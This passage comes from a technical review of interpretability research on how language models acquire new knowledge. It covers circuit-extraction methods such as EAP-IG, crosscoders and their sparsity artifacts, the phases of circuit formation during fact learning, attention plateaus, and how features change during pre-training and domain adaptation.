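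Researchers also disagree about how well EAP-IG works in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one by one and checks the output each time. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges may not connect into a working circuit. This may help explain why Ou and colleagues needed so many edges.

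*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports more favourable results, finding EAP-IG faithful and stable across six model families and two tasks. However, the results also depended heavily on the test. In Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit of 371 out of 528 components reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly when the other components kept their corrupted activations, but scored 0.35 when the researchers set those activations to zero. Zeroing is a harsh test because it can push a model outside its normal range, but a circuit that passes only the gentler test may not be able to do the task alone.

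Several newer methods address parts of the problem. One is CEAP, by Wu and colleagues. EAP-IG weights all blending steps equally, but CEAP gives more weight to those in which an edge's activation changes most. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP doesn't solve the problem of different templates.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding circuits without corrupted inputs. The method computes gradients for several paraphrases of a prompt and looks for the directions they share, on the assumption that the shared part reflects the task and the rest reflects wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, it performed about as well as EAP-IG and related methods, or better. It ranks attention heads and feed-forward matrices but not the edges between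 them, so calculating density or circuit entropy still requires another method. A simpler remedy is to repeat the extraction and keep only the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

### A shared dictionary for two checkpoints

Circuits show which components take part in a computation, but not what information they carry. Sparse autoencoders look for that information in the hidden states. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case the hidden state x at one layer:

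f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f has many more entries than the hidden state, to allow for superposition. Training penalises positive entries, so only a few are above zero for any given token. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. A hidden state for "dorvin" might break down into 4 times a bird direction plus 2 times a diving direction.

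If a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, the resulting dictionaries can't be compared feature by feature. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 512 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 512 in another. One dictionary may also have a single feature for diving birds where the other has separate features for birds and diving. Even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights, so a feature found only in the later checkpoint's dictionary may be a result of autoencoder training rather than a change in the language model.

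A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Both checkpoints process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their hidden states into one shared set of feature strengths. Each checkpoint c has its own decoder, which turns these strengths back into that checkpoint's hidden state. Bayazit and colleagues write the loss as

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖d_c,i‖

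where d_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The first sum measures how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the hidden states. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each feature and the length of its directions. Since fᵢ is the same for both checkpoints, feature 512 now means the same thing in both, and the researcher can compare the lengths of its two directions:

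relative decoder norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

If a feature's direction has length 0.2 at the old checkpoint and 0.6 at the new one, dividing the new length by the sum of the two gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the old checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both, and a value near 1 suggests it is new. Papers define this number differently. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the lengths by the larger one and rescales the result, which gives 0.83 for the same feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides the old model's length by the sum, which gives 0.25.

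A long direction doesn't show that the model uses the feature for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measure the indirect effect of each feature. They take the log-probability of a wrong completion minus that of the correct one, set the feature to zero, and see how much this difference rises. To save time, they estimate the effect with integrated gradients, as in EAP-IG. The relative indirect effect then compares the checkpoints:

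relative indirect effect = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

If removing a feature raises the difference by 0.1 at the old checkpoint and 0.9 at the new one, the relative indirect effect is 0.9. With three checkpoints, the same calculation gives three shares that add up to 1. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other gets 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect did not change. Comparing the signs of the two effects would distinguish these cases.

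Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three random seeds and found that all of them reconstructed the hidden states well, even at early checkpoints. But the crosscoders may not have learned the same features, because different dictionaries can describe the same activations. The evidence for a new feature would be stronger if that feature appeared with every seed.

### Features that only look new

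The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens. In one, called complete shrinkage, a feature is present but weak in the old model, and the penalty pushes its direction there to zero.

A simplified case shows how. Hold the feature's strength at 1 and treat its directions as single numbers, with true values of 0.3 in the old checkpoint and 2 in the new one. For each checkpoint, the crosscoder looks for the value d that minimises

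(true value − d)² + d

The best learned length is the true length minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. True lengths of 0.3 and 2 therefore become 0 and 1.5, which makes the relative decoder norm 1, so the feature looks entirely new. The true lengths would give 2/2.3, or 0.87.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the old model has the concept but the crosscoder represents it with different features in that model. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty (again at strength 1). Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't push the crosscoder toward the shared version.

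To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They calculate how much of a supposedly new feature's direction best explains the old model's activations, then divide this by the amount that best explains the new model's. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that it was already there. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its fine-tuned chat version. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling.

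The crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues has the same kind of penalty, so it could produce the same errors. Their relative indirect effect doesn't fully guard against these errors. If the penalty has shrunk a feature's direction to zero at the old checkpoint, removing the feature there has no effect, so the feature will still look new.

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a limited number of the strongest features across a batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak direction to zero, and the limit discourages duplicate features because they take up places that other features could use. On the same pair of Gemma models, the features this version classified as new showed almost no sign of either problem.

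BatchTopK may still miss features that are new. A feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error twice, so shared features have an advantage in the competition for places. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this with artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. The crosscoders learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and features in that part cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. That may be acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a feature can have serious consequences, but in a study of learning it could exaggerate how much is new.

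Small changes are harder still to find, because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the old and new models and adds a term to the loss:

L_Δ = ‖(x_new − x_old) − (W_new − W_old) f_Δ‖²

Here W_new and W_old are the two decoders, and f_Δ contains only the reserved features, which alone must account for the difference between the two models' activations. To make this difference easier to detect, the training data include each model's responses to general prompts, and both models process all of these responses.

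The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these had learned false facts from synthetic documents, which is fairly close to continual pre-training on new text. For each model, they picked the three reserved features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and strengthened or weakened them while the model generated text. This reliably induced or suppressed the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced, which is stronger evidence that the features affect that behaviour than their decoder norms alone. A broad medical or legal corpus would be a harder test because it could change thousands of features at once, and three features would then explain very little of the change.

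## In what order does the circuit for new knowledge form?

To recall a new fact, a model needs a representation of the subject that includes the fact, and attention heads that carry the fact to the position where the answer belongs. These could form together or one before the other. Ou and colleagues investigated the order by extracting circuits from four pretrained models at successive checkpoints as the models trained on biographies. The 133,408 short biographies described 50,000 people in about 10 million tokens. Four-fifths of the people had invented names, and the rest were real celebrities with invented attributes. Each person appeared 1 to 27 times, or 2.7 times on average. The team found the circuits using prompts about people's cities, majors and employers, with 300 examples for each group of facts.

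### Formation, then optimisation

Circuit entropy fell during training in all four models, meaning a few edges came to dominate the circuit. The fall was fast at first and then slowed markedly at a turning point.

| Model | Parameters | Total epochs | Turning point | Batches by then (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 25 | Epoch 7 | 2,100 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 15 | Epoch 4 | 2,400 |
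| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 10 | Epoch 1 | 1,200 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 7 | Epoch 1 | 2,400 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published batch sizes and text lengths. The larger models reached the turning point in far fewer epochs, but they trained with smaller batches and so went through more batches per epoch. Three of the four models reached the turning point after about the same number of batches. The learning rates also differed, so the results don't show that larger models form circuits faster.

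Ou and colleagues call the period before the turning point "formation", because the most important components and connections are still changing. They call the rest of training "optimisation", because the structure is fairly stable by then and further gains come from better computation within it.

A comparison of the circuits' edges supports this division. Throughout training, the edges became more similar to those at the final checkpoint, but similarity rose more slowly after the turning point. This slowdown suggests that the circuit was settling, because similarity would have risen fastest near the end if edges had kept changing at a constant rate. The rise alone would prove little, since checkpoints close together in time usually resemble each other even if the circuit never settles.

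The team also tested whether the circuit's structure affects performance. They took the sets of edges from four checkpoints of GPT-2 Small (the initial one, those just before and just after the turning point, and the final one) and ran each set with the weights of each of the other checkpoints. They scored each combination by the share of prompts for which the correct token ranked among the top ten.

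During formation, none of the four structures improved. Even the final set of edges was useless with early weights, so choosing the right connections isn't enough until training has also changed what they compute. During optimisation, all four improved, but the two later structures ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. The final structure was expected to have some advantage, because the method selected its edges using the final weights. The similar advantage of the structure from just after the turning point is more informative, because the model still had about 18 epochs of training left at that stage.

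Circuits don't always settle in this way. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) used the same extraction method during continual pre-training on text that resembled the original training data. It found that edges entered and left the circuit rapidly from epoch to epoch. A circuit taken from epoch 7, when the model's factual performance peaked, worked best at epoch 7 and then deteriorated. The circuits from the original model and from epoch 10 did best in the final epochs. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training gradually refines a single circuit.

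Part of the turnover may be noise, since repeated extractions from a single model can also give quite different circuits. The training text may also explain the disagreement. Ou and colleagues filled fixed templates with names and attributes, so a single structure could serve thousands of almost identical sentences. More varied text may not favour any one structure for long. Until someone trains the same model on both kinds of text, the two-phase pattern is best regarded as a finding about templated facts.

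### Why the order seems to run from deep layers to shallow ones

To find out which parts of the circuit changed first, Ou and colleagues sorted its attention heads into three types. They measured how much each head affected the output through the tokens of the person's name and through the tokens of the relation, such as "lives in the city of". They called a head a mover head if its effect through the name was more than ten times its effect through the relation, a relation head if it was less than a tenth, and a mixture head otherwise.

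GPT-2 Small and Medium had almost no mover heads at the start. Their share grew during formation while that of relation heads shrank, mostly in the middle and deeper layers. The share of mixture heads stayed about the same. Over time, fewer of the circuit's edges started in the lower layers and more started in the middle and deeper ones. All these changes levelled off around the turning point.

The team also converted the hidden state at the last position into token scores at each layer. The correct answer still ranked low in the middle and deeper layers during formation, but during optimisation it was often already prominent there, well before the last layer.

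The deep-to-shallow account combines these observations with the standard description of recall, in which lower feed-forward layers add information about the subject and later attention heads extract the answer. The components in the deeper layers that extract the answer stop changing at the turning point, but performance keeps rising. Ou and colleagues conclude that the later improvement comes from the lower layers, which add more information about each person.

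Another of their experiments fits this conclusion. They found some circuits using people who appeared only once and others using people who appeared frequently. Both kinds of circuit worked about equally well on the frequent people, and both did worse on people who appeared once. The model therefore seems to use the same extraction mechanism for everyone, with the difference in performance coming from how well it represents each person.

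The evidence for the first half of the account is weaker than it looks because of how the team defined mover heads. Before training, the model has no information about where an invented person lives, so a head that attends to the name can't extract the right city, and most of its useful effect may come from the relation tokens. Once lower layers start adding the city to the name's hidden state, the same head could qualify as a mover head without any change in what it attends to. Some of the growth in mover heads might therefore result from richer representations in the lower layers, which the account places later.

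The evidence for the second half is indirect, mainly that the deeper structure had stopped changing. A more direct test would freeze the lower layers after the turning point. If the account is right, most of the remaining improvement should disappear.

### A plateau before the first individual facts

Zucchet and colleagues tracked attention itself in models that they trained from scratch on their adapted biographies. Because this was initial pre-training on artificial data, the models had no older mechanisms to reuse. The standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, and it learned facts about 64,000 people over 16,000 training steps.

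Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as which cities can follow "is a native of". Its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline, the best score possible without knowing anything about individuals.
2. The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, and accuracy remained near zero.
3. Finally, the model began to link particular people to their attributes, and the loss fell below the baseline.

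The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the team varied from 4,000 to 256,000. One statistical explanation is that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can link the attributes to that person, and each person appears less often in a larger population. The phases also appeared with different learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network that doesn't use attention to combine tokens.

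While the loss stayed flat, the model attended more and more to the person's name when predicting the first token of an attribute. A different attention pattern, which combines the parts of a name at its last token, had already appeared within the first few hundred steps. The slow part was therefore learning to attend to the name when predicting the attribute.

### Why missing attention slows learning

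These attention measurements are only correlational, so Zucchet and colleagues tested the idea with an intervention they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved it at several points. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but at every layer they replaced the new model's attention weights with those that one saved reference model computed on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including the contents of its feed-forward layers.

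With attention from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Attention from later in the plateau generally helped more than attention from earlier, except that attention from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than untrained attention did. At that stage, the reference model was attending mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute. These words help with general statistics but don't identify the person.

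The explanation lies in how the error travels backwards through the network during training. A head's output o is a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions, before a final projection:

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where vⱼ is the transformed vector from position j and αⱼ is the attention it receives. If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient that reaches a position is

∂L/∂vⱼ = αⱼ · ∂L/∂o

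Suppose a model is being trained on the fact that James Frida Zhu was born in Shanghai. When it should predict "Shanghai", one attention head gives the last token of the name a weight of 0.02, so that token's position gets 2% of the error signal through this head. If the weight rises to 0.5, the signal becomes 25 times as strong. The feed-forward layers at that position need this signal to learn the fact.

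The optimiser in these experiments rescales its updates, which partly makes up for a weak signal but can't correct one that goes to the wrong place. Feed-forward layers use the same weights at every position, so updates triggered by irrelevant words can overwhelm the small update that links the name to the city. Once attention reliably reaches the name, the same errors produce updates that store much more information about individuals in the feed-forward layers.

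This gives a reason for extraction routes to form before the facts they carry, which matches the first half of the deep-to-shallow account. Other work finds a similar division of roles. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, attention learns to suppress irrelevant context while the feed-forward layer stores combinations of subject, relation and answer. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that, in transformers that memorise sequences, attention heads identify the sequence and feed-forward layers turn that identity into a prediction. We can't infer from either result how long a pretrained model would need to adapt its attention to a new domain.

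### How much of the plateau can a pretrained model skip?

A pretrained model already has attention heads that retrieve facts about known people and places. If the same heads work for new subjects, continual pre-training should show little or no plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues found good evidence for such reuse in synthetic data. They divided 64,000 fictional people into groups and trained a model on one group after another. The model learned each new group more easily than the last, until the falling learning rate slowed its progress. When they fine-tuned a trained model on 4,000 new people, its attention patterns changed very little.

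They also tried a warm-up, training the model on a subset of people before moving on to the full 128,000. This model reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the benefit didn't come merely from having fewer people to learn, the team trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. It learned 97.7% of those people's attributes, which is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000. The routes that the warm-up model built for the first group evidently helped it learn about everyone else.

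But a trained model also starts with false confidence that a new one lacks. When Zucchet and colleagues tested a trained model on people absent from its training data, it made confident wrong predictions, and its loss was higher than the no-knowledge baseline. During fine-tuning, the model had to unlearn this confidence before it could benefit from the attention patterns it had already formed. A trained model may therefore skip the original plateau but still learn slowly at first.

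*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early account of reuse in larger pretrained models. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", although no training sentence stated this. In their account, some components store the new fact as changes in their weights. Earlier components, which fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged, supply the query "John Doe", and later ones use older knowledge to turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

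The team then froze some layers during fine-tuning and measured the average rank of the correct conclusion among a set of options, where 0 is best. For conclusions of this kind, the average rank was 6.5 with the first 24 layers frozen and 0.1 with the last eight frozen. The pattern reversed for conclusions that used the new fact as the second step, such as naming the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge after learning that John Doe is the mayor of London. Their average rank was 0.5 with the first 24 layers frozen and 6.6 with the last eight frozen.

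In all these cases, the model still recalled the original fact perfectly. The early layers are therefore not essential for learning to complete a new sentence, since late layers can store the fact too. This is a further difficulty for the deep-to-shallow account, because improvement on direct completions is not enough by itself to show that the lower layers have become richer.

To learn where reusable structures come from, Feng and colleagues taught the model an invented kind of inference. They assigned a random animal to each city, so if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger." They trained the model on both kinds of statement about one set of people, then on only the "dax" statements about new people, and tested whether it could infer the matching "wug" statements.

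The model did much better when the facts came before the conclusions, or were mixed with them, than when all the conclusions came first. The same happened in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. A model that already knows where John Doe belongs can learn to reach a conclusion through that fact. Without the fact, it can only memorise the conclusion separately.

The new route was also partly separable from the facts. The researchers isolated the change in weights from training on the conclusions and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the correct new conclusions improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they added the change from training a model on the conclusions without the facts, and the rank was still 8.38.

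In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at which weights new facts require. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented films with real actors, then copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its original version. Their method can use different weights at different positions in a sentence. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new ability, while using them at every other position recovered almost none.

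The team then separated learning the form of the task from learning the facts. They trained one model on sentences of the same form but without the facts in the direction tested, and another on the facts. In Gemma and Llama, the first model's attention patterns were largely sufficient at the last token. The changes specific to each fact were in the feed-forward layers near the end of the network and in the matrices that project attention outputs back into the residual stream.

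This supports reuse, but the shared attention came from a model that had practised similar sentences, and retrieval at the last token depended on that practice. A pretrained model may need to adapt briefly to a new kind of statement, after which it can reuse what it learned for many facts. The one-layer theory similarly predicts that fine-tuning on questions has to cover enough types of relation to make stored facts accessible, but doesn't have to revisit every fact.

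The route also varies between models. Retrieval at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL relied more on information added at the first actor's name. Ou and colleagues' evidence about head types comes from two smaller GPT-2 models, so the order they describe may be less typical of newer designs. In a more natural test with Gemma and Wikipedia articles about recent films, Nief and colleagues found that the same two positions mattered, but each was less effective alone.

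Some old knowledge is also easier to reuse than the rest. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support inferences to new facts, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. Facts were more likely to be active if a simple linear map could read them from the hidden states before fine-tuning, and this predicted their usefulness better than whether the model could recall them. The result held after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurred. A model trained on a new medical corpus might therefore readily reuse its mechanisms for familiar relations, such as a company's location, but have to build new ones for a rare relation between a drug and a receptor.

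### How concept circuits change in two stages of training

The biographies test isolated facts about people. Yao and colleagues tracked the circuits for whole concepts as GPT-2 Large trained first on the fictional concepts in FICO and then on unrelated biographies. They averaged four graph measures over the concepts: density, mean k-core, global efficiency and the unevenness of eigenvector centrality.

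All four measures rose sharply for about the first 1.5 epochs of concept training and settled after epoch 5, halfway through. On average, concept circuits became denser and better connected, and influence became more concentrated in hubs. This pattern resembles the two phases in the biography experiments, but the timing in epochs isn't comparable because FICO has 30 sentences per fact. After 1.5 epochs, the model had seen each fact about 45 times. At the turning points that Ou and colleagues found, the models had seen an average fact between 3 and 19 times.

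When training moved on to biographies, the measures for the old concept circuits rose again briefly, then gradually fell and levelled off. LLaMA 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. Yao and colleagues suggest that the old circuits first become entangled with the new knowledge and later settle into a weaker form.

The 70% rule for choosing edges is another possible explanation. As the model forgets, the performance that the circuit has to reproduce shrinks, so a change in density could reflect this lower target as well as a change in how the model represents the concept. Running circuits from the start of the second stage at later checkpoints would help separate these two causes.

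The rise in density during concept training is compatible with the fall in entropy during biography training. Although rising density suggests that a circuit is spreading and falling entropy suggests that importance is concentrating in fewer edges, both can happen in the same model because Ou and colleagues fix the number of edges, while the 70% rule lets it vary.

For example, in a hypothetical circuit with 11 edges, one edge has 70% of the importance early in training and the other ten have 3% each. Later, three edges each have a third of the importance and the other eight have none.

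| | Early | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the 11 edges | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Edges needed to reach 70% | 1 | 3 |

The entropy falls because the long tail of weak edges has disappeared. But if performance followed the importance scores, a circuit would now need three edges to reach 70% instead of one. Extra edges between components already in the circuit also raise its density. In real circuits, performance may not follow the scores exactly, because an edge's effect can depend on which other edges are present.

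Eigenvector centrality becomes more uneven and entropy falls, and both changes suggest that a circuit is becoming more centralised. However, centrality depends on which components are connected, while entropy depends on how important each connection is. Ou and colleagues don't report density and Yao and colleagues don't report entropy, so confirming that the two trends occur together would require calculating both measures on the same checkpoints.

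## What happens to features when the training data are real text?

Template sentences let researchers follow a single fact or concept through training. Real text is harder to study because a model learns grammar, style and thousands of facts from it at the same time, and nobody has a list of the concepts it contains. Crosscoders are useful here because researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. The most detailed results so far come from initial pre-training, so they are only indirect evidence about continual pre-training.

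### How features form during initial pre-training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints of the models, from the random starting weights to the final training step (143,000). In a middle layer of each model, they found two main groups of features. The first group existed in the random weights, dipped suddenly around step 128 and later faded. The second group mostly began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and reached full strength at various later times.

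The training loss had already fallen a long way by then. Ge and colleagues attribute this early progress to the models learning simple statistics. The models' predictions quickly came to match how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs in the text, and the loss approached the lowest value that such statistics allow. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, models similarly learned which cities were possible long before they linked any person to one.

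Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, turning by almost a right angle. Part of this turn may reflect the features first forming, because a feature that barely exists has no meaningful direction. After that, the features rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000. Most features that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that appeared at step 1,000, which could be present in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) because the checkpoints cluster in early training.

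More complex features tended to peak later. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the correlation between its ratings and the time of the peak was 0.31. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Bayazit and colleagues show more clearly what the features respond to. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters each, looking for features that help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the teachers near the desk are". Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance (50%) at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same until 286 billion.

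The table shows how the effect of each of four Pythia features on the task was divided among three checkpoints. Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
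| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early features mostly detect particular words and word fragments, while later ones cover grammatical classes. The last row also shows that the model kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared many of their 100 most important features, but other features mattered at only one of the two. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the hidden states kept changing up to 3 trillion.

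A model can also change internally before its performance visibly improves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a model that learned to fill in masked words. Its attention began to follow sentence structure before its score on a grammar test went up.

BLOOM was trained on many languages, and some of its early features worked in only one of them. At 6 billion tokens, one feature detected main verbs only in English. Punctuation features were among the few that already worked across languages. Later checkpoints had more shared features, including one for words meaning "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language. The overlap for the four European languages dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its earlier level by 341 billion.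 Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of these features, and most of the ones Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

These results depend on the task and the layer. The "boss" feature probably ranks highly because that noun is common in the test sentences. People also had to interpret the features by reading examples, and the crosscoders covered only a middle layer. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) probed a larger BLOOM model, with 7 billion parameters, for the language of a text and found that the first layer changed most during training.

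Continual pre-training starts long after the turning point at step 1,000. If features behave as they did after that point, most old ones should survive and rotate a little, while new ones form for patterns that the old ones can't express. But Ge and colleagues trained their models on the same mixture of text throughout, and a sudden switch to medical articles might disturb the features much more.

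### Comparing a base model with its domain-trained version

No published study seems to have used crosscoders or sparse autoencoders for the obvious test, comparing a general model with a version of it trained further on medicine, law, code or a new language. Researchers have mostly compared base models with chat versions, or with models fine-tuned on something narrow. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million tokens of web text and chat. For a medical comparison, the crosscoder's training data would also need to include plenty of medical text, because concepts that rarely appear in that data contribute little to the reconstruction error.

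Such a study could find several kinds of change, and each would look different depending on the method. The table uses the dorvin, the invented bird from earlier, as its example. A frozen dictionary is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on the base model and then apply unchanged to both models.

| Change in the model | With a frozen dictionary | With a crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **New:** a dorvin direction forms | Larger reconstruction error, since the dictionary has no such feature | A direction with length only in the new model |
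| **Rotated:** the bird direction turns | The bird feature weakens and the error grows | Two long directions at an angle |
| **Strengthened:** the bird direction contributes more | The bird feature is more active on the same text | The same direction, but longer in the new model |
| **Reused:** the old bird feature starts to respond to "dorvin" | The bird feature becomes active on a new word | Possibly a "new" feature |

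A crosscoder can make a reused feature look new because it gives each feature a single strength for both models. If the ordinary bird feature were active on "dorvin", it would wrongly add a bird component to the base model's reconstruction too. The crosscoder can avoid this error by learning a second feature that points in the bird direction in the new model and has zero length in the base model. The usual measure counts this second feature as new, although the model has only applied an old direction to a new word. Checking whether a supposedly new direction matches an existing one would catch the mistake.

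Researchers who fine-tune a model for a series of tasks already use frozen dictionaries. *From Weights to Features* (2026) measures a feature's drift as the average change in its strength from the base model. *SAE-FD* (2026) separates a change in the overall pattern of strengths from a change in their size. For example, if two features go from strengths of 3 and 4 to 6 and 8, only the size has changed, but if they go to 4 and 3, the pattern has changed. Both methods use these measurements to limit change during training, and neither describes what a model learns from a new domain.

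Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, reported in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They continued next-token training of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds. In each round, the model trained only on text that its previous version had generated. A control model had the same amount of training on fresh real text, which let the researchers separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of further training. After five rounds, Pythia's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on real text was 2.13 times that of the control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times.

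In Pythia, the gap between how well the original dictionary fitted the control and how well it fitted the model trained on synthetic text kept growing. This held for three dictionary sizes and three designs. In Gemma, the effect varied with depth and was largest in the deepest of the three layers tested. Fine-tuning the dictionary on each new model removed most of the reconstruction gap, so much of the damage arose because the original dictionary no longer matched the model.

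Individual features recovered less well. Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts from the dictionary's features. In Pythia, classifiers that used all the features regained their accuracy after the dictionary adapted. But those limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse, so the information was present but spread over more features than before.

Suppose a dictionary has two features, and text about birds gives one a strength of 1 and the other a strength of 0. If the two features' directions rotate by 45 degrees within the same plane, both strengths become about 0.71. The pair still reconstructs the hidden state as well as before, but neither feature alone now represents birds. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary still has the same concepts.

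This experiment supports rotation and redistribution over wholesale loss of information, but it provides little evidence about learning a new domain. The model's self-generated text contains no new subject matter, and the control's real text came from the Pile, Pythia's original training data. The main results are differences from the control, so they also don't show how much the control's features moved.

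One relevant result comes from *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), which continued the training of ModernBERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on biomedical articles. Some versions switched to next-token prediction for a while before returning to masked words. In the first eight layers, the difference between these versions and those that never switched was more than nine times the difference between runs with different random seeds. Next-token training can evidently cause lasting changes in early layers, but the comparison is between two ways of adapting the model, so it doesn't show which features the medical text added.

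### Why a general dictionary misses domain concepts

A study of domain training also needs a dictionary that can represent the domain. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features, and its training favors using them for common patterns. For example, a feature for the word "often" may reduce the total error more than one for a rare disease. The language model can represent the disease even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

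*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

The team trained new dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and leaving the language models unchanged. On medical text, these dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the hidden states than Gemma Scope, a set of general dictionaries for the same models. Their features include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. Gemma Scope's examples on the same kind of text include "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

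Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since the medical dictionaries were trained on the kind of text used for the test. O'Neill and colleagues found further evidence when they used a linear map to predict each dictionary's errors from the hidden states. The general dictionaries' errors were more predictable, which suggests that these dictionaries had missed linear features that a dictionary could have learned.

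Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general dictionary and trained a small second one to reconstruct what the first had missed:

error = hidden state − general dictionary's reconstruction

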